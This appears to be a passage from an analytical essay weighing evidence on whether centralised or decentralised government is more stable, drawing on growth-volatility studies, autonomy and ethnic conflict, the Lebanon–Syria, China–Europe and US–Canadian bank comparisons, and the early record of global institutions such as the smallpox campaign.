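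The Church's marriage rules may also have changed how people trade, save and trust strangers, and any of these changes could stabilise an economy independently of democracy. The instrument passed a standard statistical check, but this check only tests whether exposure to the Western Church and exposure to the Eastern Church give compatible estimates. If both estimates are biased in the same direction, the instrument can still pass.

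Millemaci and colleagues' definition of democracy also makes democracies look steadier than they are. They counted a country as democratic only if it was a democracy throughout the decade. A democracy that suffered an economic collapse and then a coup would go into the non-democratic group for those ten years, and so would its collapse.

### Booms that turn into slumps

Yearly swings can hide slower changes, such as fifteen years of rapid growth followed by fifteen of decline. In *Democracy, Diversification, and Growth Reversals*, Cuberes and Jerzmanowski (2008) looked for these slower changes in output per worker relative to the United States between 1950 and 2000. They used a statistical test to find the years when a country's trend changed, and required at least ten years between changes. They found 208 changes, or about 1.8 per country, and nearly half were accelerations.

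They then asked how growth before a break predicted growth after it. Suppose a country has been catching up with the United States by 3 points a year when its trend breaks. Their estimates imply that this catch-up lowers its later growth by about half a point if it is as democratic as Western countries, and by about 2 points if it is as undemocratic as Argentina was under military rule in 1980. Less democratic countries also had reversals more often. Income, oil exports, corruption, inflation and several other controls did not explain this. Swings in the prices of a country's exported minerals and fuels seemed to contribute, but the effect of democracy remained. Many of the estimates for how often reversals happen are only barely statistically significant.

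They argue that autocracies make it harder to start a firm, so investment goes into fewer industries. The economy booms if one of these does well and slumps when its good luck ends. This explanation does not rely on rulers being good or bad. It supports Taleb and Treverton's warning about undiversified economies better than their warning about centralised decisions, since a centralised government that let anyone open a business would avoid the problem.

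### How much depends on the ruler

In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), the economist William Easterly accepts that growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy but doubts the usual explanation. He distinguishes three possible reasons: autocratic leaders may differ from one another more than democratic leaders do, autocratic systems may differ more than democratic ones, or democracies may cope better with outside shocks, such as a fall in the price of an export.

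If autocratic systems were the main cause of differences in growth, some autocracies would grow quickly for decades while others grew slowly. But lasting differences between countries accounted for less than 10% of the variance in yearly growth. If leaders were the main cause, growth would be fairly steady within each leader's term and would change sharply when a new leader took over. Easterly compared the variation within terms with the variation between leaders, using several datasets.

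Leaders' growth records would differ even if leaders had no influence, because a leader who serves for five years may happen to get five lucky years. Easterly therefore simulated a world in which leaders made no difference. The table gives results for 107 countries between 1952 and 1999, in percentage points of yearly growth. The third row subtracts the variance due to chance from the observed variance.

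| Standard deviation of growth | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Between leaders, as observed | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Between leaders, if only chance were at work | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Between leaders, after removing chance | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| From year to year within one leader's term | 5.1 | 2.5 |

Autocratic leaders differ from one another slightly more than democratic leaders do, but most of the difference between the two systems is in the bottom row. These figures may exaggerate the influence of leaders, since slow growth can lead to a leader's removal. However, the result depends on the data. In a smaller sample of 75 countries from the same source, autocratic leaders differed far more than democratic ones.

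The best evidence that rulers matter comes from Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Nobody chooses the timing of such deaths, so they come close to an experiment. Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, for better or worse, but not measurably after the deaths of democratic leaders. Easterly accepts this but points out that about two-thirds of any unusual growth after a death had disappeared five years later. Effects that fade so quickly cannot explain why Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore outgrew the world average by 3 or 4 percentage points for decades.

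Later work makes it even harder to credit particular rulers with economic growth. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) estimated the contributions of 650 leaders to growth and could distinguish only about 45 from zero. It still found more underlying variation among autocrats than among democratic leaders, whereas an earlier draft, *Shrinking dictators*, had found at least as much among the democrats. Rizio and Skali (2020) found that between 1858 and 2010, autocrats who presided over unusually fast growth were only as common as chance would predict, while those who presided over unusually slow growth were more common than that. This fits badly with the idea that autocracy is as likely to produce unusually fast growth as unusually slow growth.

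*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) infers how much governments cared about the long run from outcomes in more than 100 countries. Democracies scored higher on this measure on average.

Easterly's results count against the idea that a country with one ruler simply gets a good one or a bad one. They count less against another reading of Sah, in which a ruler whom nobody can overrule may make a good decision one year and a terrible one the next. This would appear as variation within a single term, but the data cannot distinguish an erratic ruler from a country that suffers many outside shocks.

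Autocracies also tend to be poor, small, prone to civil war and dependent on commodity exports, all of which are associated with volatile growth. When Easterly controlled only for civil war, population and commodity exports, moving from the bottom to the top of a 21-point democracy scale was associated with a drop in volatility of about 2.6 points. When he added every other plausible control, the estimate fell to about 1.5 points and he could not distinguish it from zero. He doesn't take this as evidence that democracy has no effect, because so many overlapping controls make any one cause hard to detect. Some of the controls may also be ways in which autocracy causes volatility. If Cuberes and Jerzmanowski are right that autocracy keeps an economy dependent on a few products, controlling for that dependence removes part of autocracy's effect from the estimate.

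The finding that established democracies have steadier growth and fewer economic disasters holds up. It is much less clear how far democracy causes this, and the quality of individual rulers seems to explain little of it.

### Democracies can be centralised

A more basic limitation of these studies as evidence about decentralised governance is that they measure democracy. Polity, the 21-point scale that Easterly used, rates countries on criteria such as political competition and limits on the executive. Knutsen's finer score covers elected officials, fair elections, freedom of speech and association, and the right to vote. Neither measures whether a province can pass its own laws or raise its own taxes.

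New Zealand and Switzerland are both full democracies, but one chamber of parliament can change almost any law by a simple majority in New Zealand, while Swiss cantons have wide powers of their own. In China, an autocracy, local governments do most of the public spending. Easterly notes that the United States has had Polity's top score since 1871, although black citizens and women have gained much stronger rights since then. The score also stayed the same as federal spending rose from about 3% of the economy in 1900 to more than 20% today.

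The studies still bear on Sah's conjecture, because a national parliament, courts and a free press spread authority widely without giving any of it to regions. Voters can remove a disastrous government in unitary New Zealand as easily as in federal Switzerland. But the growth figures are not evidence for stronger provinces or for a world of many sovereign states.

The Regional Authority Index, built by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues, comes closer to what we need. It scores the authority of regional governments out of 30 for each year since 1950. Up to 18 points are for self-rule, such as control over policy, taxes and borrowing within the region, and up to 12 are for shared rule, meaning a say in national laws, budgets and constitutional changes. Regional authority has grown in many more countries than it has shrunk in, so researchers can compare countries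 before and after a change.

Regions with a lot of shared rule take part in a common government, which is closer to a polycentric order than to the independent units in Sah's variance formula. A high total score therefore does not necessarily mean that regions are separate from one another. A study that finds an effect of the total score should also report the effects of self-rule and shared rule separately.

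### Autonomy and ethnic conflict

Much of the research on decentralisation across countries concerns violence, not economic growth. A minority that governs its own region may have less reason to rebel, but a regional government may also give a separatist movement money, officials and a platform.

Dawn Brancati studied thirty democracies between 1985 and 2000 and found that decentralisation can both reduce and increase ethnic conflict and secessionism. It reduced them directly by bringing government closer to people and giving them more chances to take part. But it also encouraged regional parties, which compete in only one part of the country. These parties strengthened regional identities, passed laws that favoured some groups over others, and mobilised people for conflict. The overall effect therefore depends on how strong regional parties become, which depends partly on electoral rules,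 such as whether parties must compete in several regions.

Brancati's sample contains only democracies, which avoids confusing the effects of democracy with those of decentralisation. Her results therefore provide little evidence about whether an autocracy would become more stable if it gave power to its regions.

Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug, Andreas Schädel and Julian Wucherpfennig (2015) studied ethnic groups around the world since the Second World War. They found that regional autonomy made civil conflict less likely where a group had no history of fighting the state. After a conflict, autonomy alone might be too little and too late to prevent another one, but it could still help if the group also had a share of power in the central government. The second finding is a problem for the view that decentralisation can substitute for a working national government.

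David Siroky and John Cuffe found that groups that had lost autonomy were more likely to seek secession than groups that still had it or had never had it. Taking autonomy away may therefore be risky, which weakens the case for granting it as an experiment.

### When troubled states decentralise

Governments often grant autonomy because they fear a rebellion, and this can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose that, without autonomy, 50 troubled countries each have a 40% chance of civil war in the next decade and 50 calm ones each have a 5% chance, and that autonomy halves the risk in both groups. If 40 of the troubled countries and 10 of the calm ones grant it, the expected rate of civil war is 16.5% among countries with autonomy and 12% among those without.

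| | Troubled countries | Calm countries | Expected wars | Wars per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With autonomy | 40, each at 20% | 10, each at 2.5% | 8.25 | 16.5% |
| Without autonomy | 10, each at 40% | 40, each at 5% | 6 | 12% |

A researcher who compared the two rows would conclude that autonomy causes war. The bias can also make autonomy look better than it is, if a government refuses it to the groups it considers most dangerous and grants it to those who would never have fought. Trouble may also have preceded centralisation in Taleb and Treverton's examples of rulers who centralised before a collapse.

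Comparing each country with itself over time, as Knutsen did for growth, removes the effect of lasting differences such as terrain or colonial borders. It does not help if the trouble began shortly before the reform, which is when a frightened government would act.

Cederman and colleagues used colonial history as an instrument for autonomy. Britain often governed its colonies through regional authorities, whereas France rarely did, and many new states inherited these practices. A state's colonial past therefore affects how much autonomy its groups have, for reasons that predate its current troubles. With this method, autonomy appeared to prevent more conflict than a simple comparison suggested, as we would expect if troubled states are more likely to decentralise. But French and British colonies also inherited different laws and schools, and France kept troops in several former colonies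 after independence. If these differences affected the risk of war, the method would wrongly attribute their effects to autonomy.

The timing of a reform sometimes has nothing to do with local troubles. When Indonesia introduced direct elections for district heads in 2005, each district switched only when its current head's term ended. Researchers can therefore compare districts that switched early with those that switched late, much as Jones and Olken used the deaths of leaders. This kind of evidence is more convincing about causes. It can show what local elections do to a district's roads or budgets, but not whether the elections make Indonesia as a whole less likely to break up, because every district belongs to the same country.

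### Treisman's doubts about general arguments

In *The Architecture of Government*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2007) examines the main arguments for and against decentralisation one at a time. He concludes that many of the arguments for letting communities choose their own rulers could be right in particular cases, "but none seemed likely to hold in general". He also could not find observable conditions that would predict when the benefits would outweigh the costs.

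Treisman's method was to show that equally plausible reasoning often leads to the opposite result. Lewis (2009), in a review of *The Architecture of Government*, gives the example of taxes. Adding another level of government may raise the total tax burden, because each level draws on the same taxpayers and ignores what the others take. But taxes may not rise if the levels compete for votes or leave the spending to one another.

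Treisman also thinks that people often credit political decentralisation with benefits that come from administrative decentralisation. Under administrative decentralisation, a central government posts officials to the regions and lets them adapt policy to local conditions. Under political decentralisation, local people choose their own governments, which have sole authority over some decisions. A national ministry with good local offices could therefore use some of the local knowledge that Hayek valued, if its officials reported honestly.

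#### Who tries new policies

A well-known argument for federalism is that states can serve as laboratories, as the American judge Louis Brandeis put it in 1932. Taleb's praise of trial and error relies on a similar idea. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, object that central governments can also try different policies in different places, and often do. A 2003 survey found well over 100 pilot schemes in the United Kingdom during the previous five years.

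Their model has three districts and two periods. In the first period, each district either keeps its old policy, which is worth 0, or tries a new one, which is worth $S$ if it succeeds and $-F$ if it fails. In the second period, districts can copy a success. Suppose that $S$ and $F$ are both 1, that a new policy has a 35% chance of success, and that successes work equally well everywhere. A district that experiments alone expects to lose 0.30 in the first period and gain 0.35 in the second, a net gain of 0.05. If another district is already experimenting, a district expects 0.35 from waiting and about 0.28 from experimenting as well. Only one district therefore experiments, and the three together expect to gain 0.75, compared with about 1.28 if they all experimented. Knowledge is a public good in this model, and the districts free ride on one another.

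A national government has a reason to count the benefits to other districts, but it can also experiment too much. Suppose an experiment has only a 15% chance of success. The district that runs it then loses 0.55 and each of the other two gains 0.15, so the country as a whole loses 0.25. A candidate for national office can still win by promising to run the experiment in one district, because the other two benefit and their support is enough. Cai and Treisman conclude that centralisation usually produces too much experimentation and decentralisation too little. When some policies look more promising than others, separate districts may all pick the same favourite, whereas a central government would try several.

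The model assumes that local and national governments are equally competent and that voters can hold both to their promises. It leaves out any advantage local governments have in choosing experiments that suit their area, and because it relies on elections, it does not apply to dictatorships. It also measures how much governments learn, not how much damage a bad policy can do. A central government that tests a policy in one district limits the damage as well as a federation does, but it can also skip the test and impose the policy everywhere. In a federation, that could happen only if all the states made the same choice, which is plausible if they all favour the same idea.

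## Paired cases: Lebanon and Syria, China and Europe, American and Canadian banks

A paired comparison follows two similar cases through their crises, in more detail than a study of a hundred countries allows. Writers on centralised and decentralised rule often compare Lebanon with Syria, imperial China with divided Europe, and American banks with Canadian ones.

### Lebanon and Syria in 2015

Taleb and Treverton built their article around Lebanon and Syria. In early 2011 Syria looked more stable than Lebanon, which had been through fifteen years of civil war and, in 2005, the murder of a former prime minister, Rafiq Hariri. By the end of 2013 the war in Syria had killed more than 100,000 people. Lebanon had taken in many refugees, but its rate of violent death that year was still lower than that of Washington, D.C.

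Taleb and Treverton attributed Lebanon's stability to its small size, its open economy and the power-sharing among religious groups that followed its civil war. In Syria, the ruling Baath Party had replaced the bustle of the old markets with Soviet-style administration. Taleb and Treverton thought Syria's greatest weakness was that it had no recent experience of recovering from turmoil.

Taleb deserves some credit for naming Syria before its civil war. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he wrote that dictatorships that looked calm, such as Syria and Saudi Arabia, faced a greater risk of chaos than Italy.

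Paul Stares, a specialist in conflict prevention at the Council on Foreign Relations, replied in *Foreign Affairs* a few months after the 2015 article. He doubted that the five markers of fragility would have picked out Syria. Its economy was diversified, according to its central bank's figures, with 22% of output from agriculture, 25% from industry and extraction, 23% from retail and 12% from tourism. Its external debt had dropped sharply in 2005 and stayed low, while Lebanon's had grown substantially. The regime had also survived an uprising in Hama in 1982 and the handover from Hafez al-Assad to his son in 2000. Stares blamed the war on rule by a religious minority, fighting in neighbouring Iraq and years of drought.

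| Marker of fragility | Syria before 2011 | Lebanon in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised decisions | Yes | Disputable |
| Undiversified economy | No, on Stares's figures | Partly: reliant on banks and money from abroad |
| High debt | No | Yes |
| Little political change | Yes | No |
| No record of surviving large shocks | Disputed | No |

The last entry for Syria depends on how far back one looks. Taleb and Treverton count roughly the previous two decades, which leaves out Hama, and the handover of 2000 was a mild test. So Syria shows two or three markers of fragility and Lebanon one or two. But Lebanon's clearest marker was debt, which Taleb and Treverton call perhaps the most critical source of fragility, though they did not mention it in Lebanon's case.

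The first row is disputable because Lebanon is legally a unitary state whose municipalities, unlike Switzerland's cantons, have little money or power. Its large religious blocs share influence within the central government, where each holds some of the offices and can obstruct the others.

### Lebanon's collapse

Stares warned in 2015 that Lebanon's resilience might not last, since some things break under accumulated stress without a sudden shock. One of several experts whom the Carnegie Endowment (2017) asked about Lebanon's debt said the country was edging towards collapse unless it changed course drastically. The central bank was sustaining the debt by attracting foreign currency from banks that already held too many government bonds.

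The money stopped coming in 2019. Banks closed for two weeks that October and then limited withdrawals, the government defaulted in March 2020, and the Lebanese pound later lost more than 98% of its value. According to the World Bank's *Fragile Stabilization Fuels Growth in Lebanon* (2025), output fell by nearly 40% between 2019 and 2024. That includes a 7.1% drop in 2024, a year of war, so the country had already lost about a third of its output before then. Noria Research reports that the crises pushed more than 80% of the population into poverty, measured by several kinds of deprivation.

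In *A Lebanese Technology Transfer*, his postface to a book on the crisis, Taleb says Lebanon's central bank ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. It offered about 7% on deposits that were dollars in name only, when real dollars earned almost nothing, and it held the currency artificially steady so that people would trust these deposits. Savers closed their workshops and retired early to live on the interest. "Nothing fragilizes more than artificial stability," he writes. He says he warned of the danger in 1998, in a talk the central bank sponsored, and was insulted for it for twenty years.

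This is a good example of the suppressed volatility that Taleb and Blyth described in 2011, and a single central institution suppressed it, which helps Taleb's case. It also makes the 2015 article harder to defend. If Taleb had distrusted Lebanon's finances since 1998, he had the information he needed to apply the debt marker, yet he and Treverton still presented Lebanon as the more stable of the two countries.

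A second explanation is much harder to reconcile with the article. Middle East Eye describes a World Bank report that accused the Lebanese authorities of deliberately running "Ponzi finance" to sustain power-sharing among religious groups, a system Taleb and Treverton had listed among Lebanon's strengths. On this reading, every bloc needed public money for its followers, none could make the others give theirs up, and borrowing kept all of them content. Elghossain (2020) likewise argued early in the crisis that a constitution built around elite bargaining made matters worse whenever the elite fell out.

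The slow recovery fits the second explanation better than the first. Gulf Times' *IMF welcomes Lebanon bank law changes as 'major step'* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund praised parliament's August 2026 amendments to the law on winding up failed banks. But Naharnet's *IMF says more work needed on Lebanon reforms* (2026) reports that parliament had still not voted on the law that would share out the banks' losses. The government estimated those losses at about \$70 billion in 2022, more than the country's annual output before the crisis. The banks and several parties dispute the text. Seven years after the crash, many groups can still block a settlement and nobody can impose one, which is the weakness of a body where every member has a veto.

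War came on top of this after Hezbollah, an armed movement that Iran backs, began firing on Israel in October 2023. The full-scale war that followed in late 2024 killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon, according to InfoPro's *The 2026 War* (2026). In March 2026 Hezbollah attacked again, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. Naharnet's *World Bank projects Lebanon economy to contract by 6.4% due to war* (2026) gives a toll of more than 4,300 dead by the summer. Despite a ceasefire, nearly 300,000 people could not go home in November, according to the UN figures in Prensa Latina's *About 300,000 people remain displaced in Lebanon despite ceasefire* (2026).

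Lebanon's cabinet ordered neither attack. One armed group could commit the whole country to a war, much as the most optimistic nation decides for everyone in Bostrom's example of cooling the planet. Lebanon had no unified military, the one thing Taleb and Treverton wanted every state to centralise, and none of their five markers covers the lack of one.

### Syria after the article

Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for almost ten years after the article appeared, with Russian and Iranian help, until rebel forces overthrew him in a campaign of less than two weeks. He fled on 8 December 2024, ending more than 13 years of civil war and half a century of his family's rule (Naharnet, *Syria president vows to rebuild country, two years after Assad's fall*, 2026). The war had killed around half a million people, and in its first decade the economy shrank by more than half.

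The new government has been recentralising power. Reprisal killings, mostly of members of Assad's Alawite minority, followed attacks by his supporters in March 2025, and Druze and Bedouin groups fought in the south that July. *Two years after Assad's fall, Syria weighs gains and challenges ahead* (Sheikh Ali and Lin, 2026) reports that the Kurdish-led force that had run the north-east as a largely autonomous region dissolved itself as an independent army in late August 2026. Its commander, Mazloum Abdi, now advises the president. Siroky and Cuffe find that groups which lose their autonomy are more likely to seek secession, which is a reason to watch the north-east. On Taleb and Treverton's view, a single army is the right choice, and the risk is that the capital takes over too much else as well.

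The comparison still supports part of the 2015 argument. Syria's breakdown was far deadlier than Lebanon's, and Lebanon's communities have not returned to civil war even after losing their savings. But by 2026 the two countries are no longer a good contrast between a stable system and an unstable one, because both have collapsed. Syria collapsed through a rebellion against a ruler whom nobody could remove peacefully, and Lebanon through borrowing that no one had the power to stop.

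### The other ratings

The next table compares the article's other ratings with later events.

| Country | Rating in 2015 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Fragile | Oil price fell by more than half in 2014–16; the monarchy survived |
| Bahrain | Extremely fragile | Monarchy survived; Naharnet listed Iranian drones aimed at it in November 2026 |
| Egypt | Fragile | Same president; currency lost over four-fifths of its value by 2024 |
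| Venezuela | Fragile | Default in 2017; output fell by more than two-thirds; over 7 million people left |
| Russia | Moderately fragile to fragile | Invaded Ukraine in 2022; brief mutiny in 2023 |
| Turkey | Moderately fragile | Failed coup in 2016; currency lost over 90% of its value by 2025 |
| Iran | Fragile, perhaps improving | Mass protests in 2019 and 2022; supreme leader killed in the 2026 war |
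| Italy | No signs of fragility | Six governments between 2014 and 2022; same constitution |
| Thailand | Possibly antifragile | Army-backed constitution in 2017; courts removed prime ministers in 2024 and 2025 |
| Former Soviet states | Relatively stable | War in Ukraine; wars between Armenia and Azerbaijan; deadly unrest in Kazakhstan |
| China | Burdens outweigh gains | Property slump from 2021; no political crisis |

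Taleb and Treverton did not say what would prove a rating wrong, so almost any case could count for or against them. Turkey's failed coup could be a sign of a weak state or a strong one. Stares made the same complaint about Egypt, which might be fragile because its revolution failed or resilient because the generals restored order so quickly.

Suppose a country "breaks" if, in the ten years to the end of 2024, its government is removed by force, it defaults on its foreign debt, or its output per person falls by a fifth. A break in a country rated safe counts as a miss. A decade without a break in a country rated fragile is a less serious miss, because a fragile country can go ten years without a shock large enough to break it.

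They gave clear ratings to eleven countries, not counting the middling cases or Syria, which was already at war. They rated four as fragile (Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Egypt and Venezuela), and one of these broke. They rated seven as safe (Italy, Lebanon and the five Asian countries that had come through the crisis of 1997–98), and one of these also broke. If the four fragile ratings had been assigned at random, at least one of the two countries that broke would have been rated fragile 62% of the time. A forecast that none of the eleven would break would have been right nine times, while the ratings were right seven times.

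Eleven countries are too few to show that the markers are useless, but the markers did not beat the simplest baseline. Including the former Soviet states would make the score worse, because Ukraine is one of them. Stares pointed out in 2015 that Ukraine's president had already fallen and a war had begun there, so the label was doubtful when it was published.

Taleb could answer that the ratings describe how countries respond to shocks, so a country's rating is untested until it has one. But Saudi Arabia did have a shock, a large fall in the price of oil, which is the example Taleb and Treverton used to illustrate accelerating harm. The government paid its bills out of foreign reserves that had stood above \$700 billion. Taleb praises this kind of redundancy elsewhere, but none of the five markers covers savings.

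A stronger baseline than "nothing happens" is the model Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, which used four facts about each country: its regime type, its infant mortality, whether its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. It identified more than 80% of outbreaks of instability two years ahead. In their data, full autocracies were fairly stable. The regimes most prone to instability were partial democracies with politics split into hostile factions, a description that fits Lebanon better than Saudi Arabia.

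### China and Europe

A single government ruled China, from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea, in 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300, and after Rome no empire held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades.

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, argue that China tended towards unity and Europe towards division because their threats came from different directions. China was fairly isolated except in the north, where horse-riding nomads raided it repeatedly. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, including Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. The paper models each continent as a line, with enemies beyond one end or both, to work out how many states can afford to defend it.

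Suppose, for example, that ten provinces lie in a row and each can pay at most 1 a year for defence. If a single enemy in the north costs 6 to hold off and the provinces form two states of five, the northern state can raise only 5 and falls. If all ten unite, they can pay 0.6 each and survive. Now suppose there are two enemies, one at each end, and each costs 3 to hold off, or 6 for an army based at the far end. Two states, each guarding its own border, pay 0.6 per province. An empire with its capital at one end pays 3 for the near border and 6 for the far one, which is 0.9 per province.

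Ko and colleagues test this with records of nomadic attacks on China. Each additional attack per decade was associated with an increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability of unified rule. China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade on average, which would add some 16 to 21 points. They can be fairly confident that the attacks made unified rule more likely, because drought and cold on the steppe drove many of the raids, and Chinese rulers could not affect the weather.

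#### Quiet growth and rare disasters

Unity let the Chinese empire tax lightly, because it did not have to fight rival states on its own territory, and its population grew faster in peacetime. But its disasters were larger. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people each, and two in Europe, although Europe had more wars. They caution that all such death tolls are highly speculative and that only the order of magnitude matters. Most victims died of hunger and disease when a whole empire fell apart.

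This looks like Taleb's trade of many small troubles for a few large ones, and it is some of the best evidence he could cite. How much harm the trade does depends on how often disasters occur. Suppose a united continent's population grows by 0.4% a year but falls by a third once every 250 years, while a divided continent's grows by 0.25% a year without a collapse. After 250 years, the united continent's population has grown by 81% and the divided one's by 87%. If the collapse came only every 500 years, the united continent would be well ahead.

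Yet the comparison cannot show that unity caused the disasters, because the steppe both made China unite and supplied many of the invaders. Ko and colleagues note that their three worst examples, the An Lushan rebellion, the Mongol invasions and the Manchu conquest of the Ming, all involved nomads. Even Guangzhou, the southernmost of China's big cities, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is. Ko and colleagues' model implies that small northern states could not have paid for their defence, so a divided China might have suffered just as badly, one kingdom after another.

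#### Scheidel's case for fragmentation

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's failure to rebuild the Roman Empire made the modern economy possible. At its height the empire ruled about four in five Europeans, and no later state ruled much more than one in five. Kings competed with one another and had to bargain with nobles, churches, towns and parliaments at home. A thinker or merchant turned away in one country could try another, and no ruler could stop a line of inquiry across the whole continent. Ko and colleagues cite Jared Diamond's version of this argument, in which a single despot in China could stop an innovation and repeatedly did.

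If Scheidel is right, fragmentation made Europe richer and more inventive, but not necessarily more stable. Judged by long survival, China was far more stable. Its dynasties rose and fell, but the empire outlasted Rome and was repeatedly restored until 1912, while most of the 114 European states on the map of 1300 have disappeared. One could even argue that the Chinese imperial order was so stable that it harmed China.

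Europe also suffered from competition among its states. The Thirty Years War of 1618–48 matched the death tolls of the worst wars in China. A comparison that stops around 1750 makes Europe look better than it should because it omits the two world wars, which grew out of rivalry among European states and killed tens of millions of people on the continent. By then, European powers had also inflicted a great deal of violence on their colonies. Division into many states had kept most of Europe's disasters local for centuries, but it stopped doing so once industry, railways and alliances tied those states together. China also suffered a catastrophe in this period, the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, which killed perhaps 20 million people or more, so neither pattern looks safe in the industrial age.

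### American and Canadian banks

American and Canadian banks are the best matched of these pairs because the two countries share a border, a common-law tradition and many of the same economic shocks. The numbers below come from American regulators' counts and the Canadian record.

| Period | American banks that failed | Canadian banks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–29 | About 5,700 | 1 |
| 1930–33 | About 9,000 | 0 |
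| 2008–12 | 465 | 0 |

The 9,000 American banks that failed were more than a third of the country's total. Canada had only ten or so banks at the time, with several thousand branches between them, so we should compare the share of banks that failed rather than the number. No Canadian banks failed during the Depression, so Canada's share was zero.

*Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2015) traces the difference to the early nineteenth century. Many Americans feared concentrated financial power. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832, and the states went on to license thousands of banks, often forbidding them to open branches. Canada gave its national parliament authority over banking in 1867 and licensed a few banks that could operate nationwide.

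A one-town bank depends on that town's harvest, but a nationwide bank can cover a bad year on the prairies with profits from Toronto. Suppose a country has ten regions, and each year every region has an independent one-in-ten chance of a slump that costs its lenders 7. If each region has its own bank with capital of 3, one bank fails every year on average. If a single bank with capital of 30 serves all ten, it survives any year with up to four slumps and fails about once in 600 years. When it fails, though, the whole country loses its bank at once, and a slump in every region at the same time would ruin the single bank and the ten small ones alike.

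The second part of their explanation is that by 2008 Canada's big banks had taken over mortgage lending and investment banking, so one regulator could see the main dangers. The American system had pushed the same business out to securities firms and money-market funds, and several competing regulators each watched a part of it. *Why Canada Didn't Have a Banking Crisis in 2008* (NBER, 2011) concludes that size and diversification made Canada's banks more robust.

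American banks in the early 1930s are an awkward case for Taleb's preference for ten small banks over one large one, which depends on the small banks getting into trouble at different times. These banks suffered from the same fall in farm prices and the same panics, and the law kept each of them from spreading its risks. As Taleb might reply, regulation had kept them small, and in a free market many of them would have merged.

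Canada's record also has limits. According to the Richmond Fed's *Why Was Canada Exempt from the Financial Crisis?*, the country had gone 180 years without a crisis. But a country with a 1.7% risk of crisis each year, or roughly one crisis in sixty years, would still go 180 years without one about one time in twenty. Two regional Canadian banks failed in 1985. From 2008, the government bought about C\$69 billion of insured mortgages to keep the banks supplied with cash. Sound banks also did not spare Canadians the Depression, in which output fell about as far as it did in the United States.

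Canada had larger banks, nationwide branches and a single regulator, and comparing only two countries cannot show which of these mattered. Comparisons within the United States help a little. The economist Mark Carlson studied individual American banks in the 1930s and found that those with branches were less likely to survive. They had relied on the safety of spreading their loans and held smaller reserves, which left them exposed when the whole country slumped. If that holds more widely, branches alone do not explain the stability of Canada's banks, and the strict supervision of a few banks explains more of it.

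### How the choice of pair decides the lesson

Comparing a pair of cases can disprove a claim that something always happens. Canada is a counterexample to the idea that many small units are always safer than a few large ones, and Syria to the idea that a strong police state is always safer than a quarrelsome democracy. A close comparison can also reveal a mechanism, such as the way Lebanon's banks drew savings out of its workshops, but not how often that mechanism operates.

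Writers usually pick their pairs after they know the outcome, which makes it easy to find one that supports their view. Suppose there are ten centralised and ten decentralised states, each with a 20% chance of collapsing over some period. The chance that at least one centralised state collapses while at least one decentralised state survives is 89%, and the chance of the reverse is also 89%. Both kinds of pair exist about four times in five, so each side has an example it can use to write a persuasive article.

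Replacing one case in a pair with another real one can weaken or reverse the pair's lesson. If Jordan replaces Syria in the comparison with Lebanon, the centralised state is the more stable one. Jordan is a centralised monarchy with few resources, it took in more than 600,000 registered Syrian refugees, and it has had neither a civil war nor a banking collapse since Lebanon's crisis began. Europe's example is a weaker argument for fragmentation beside eighteenth-century India, where the Mughal Empire broke into competing states and a British trading company conquered them one by one. Iceland, like Canada, had a banking system dominated by a few large banks, but its three biggest all failed within about a week in October 2008.

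## The record of global institutions

No government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no direct evidence of how stable one would be. The closest evidence comes from treaties and agencies that almost every country joined, which vary in how centralised they are. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. They place trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), near the centralised end and environmental treaties well towards the decentralised end.

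Even the strongest of these bodies could not force a large country to remain a member or obey. They are all closer to polycentric orders than to centralised rule, so their record provides little evidence about the kind of world state Wendt predicts.

### Smallpox

In the mid-1960s smallpox killed about two million people a year. The World Health Organization (WHO) had set the goal of eradication in 1958, on a Soviet proposal, but got little done at first. The campaign revived in 1965, according to Jones & Bartlett Learning, when the WHO set up a Smallpox Eradication Unit and the United States, the largest donor, promised more money and technical help. The unit sent affected countries vaccine and kits for collecting samples. It also had laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands test the vaccine, because much of what countries had been using was too weak.

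The original plan against smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every affected country. A better method came from eastern Nigeria, where William Foege ran the smallpox and measles work. In early 1967, as Lane recounts, Foege found a substantial epidemic in several communities of Ogoja Province. He was short of vaccine, so he worked out which villages had cases, partly by asking missionaries who had two-way radios, and vaccinated only there. "We were surprised to have smallpox disappear within weeks," he told PRI (2013), since his team had reached a small fraction of the population. Health officials now call this method surveillance and containment. The British had suggested much the same approach in the 1890s.

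Vaccinating only the close contacts of smallpox patients takes far less vaccine than mass vaccination. Suppose each patient would infect three other people. The epidemic shrinks if vaccination prevents more than two of those three infections. Mass vaccination does this by protecting more than two-thirds of the population, which is about 667,000 people in a province of a million. If the province has 50 patients with 40 close contacts each, vaccinating every contact takes 2,000 doses. This approach depends on finding patients quickly, which was fairly easy with smallpox because it caused an unmistakable rash and patients rarely infected anyone before they were visibly ill.

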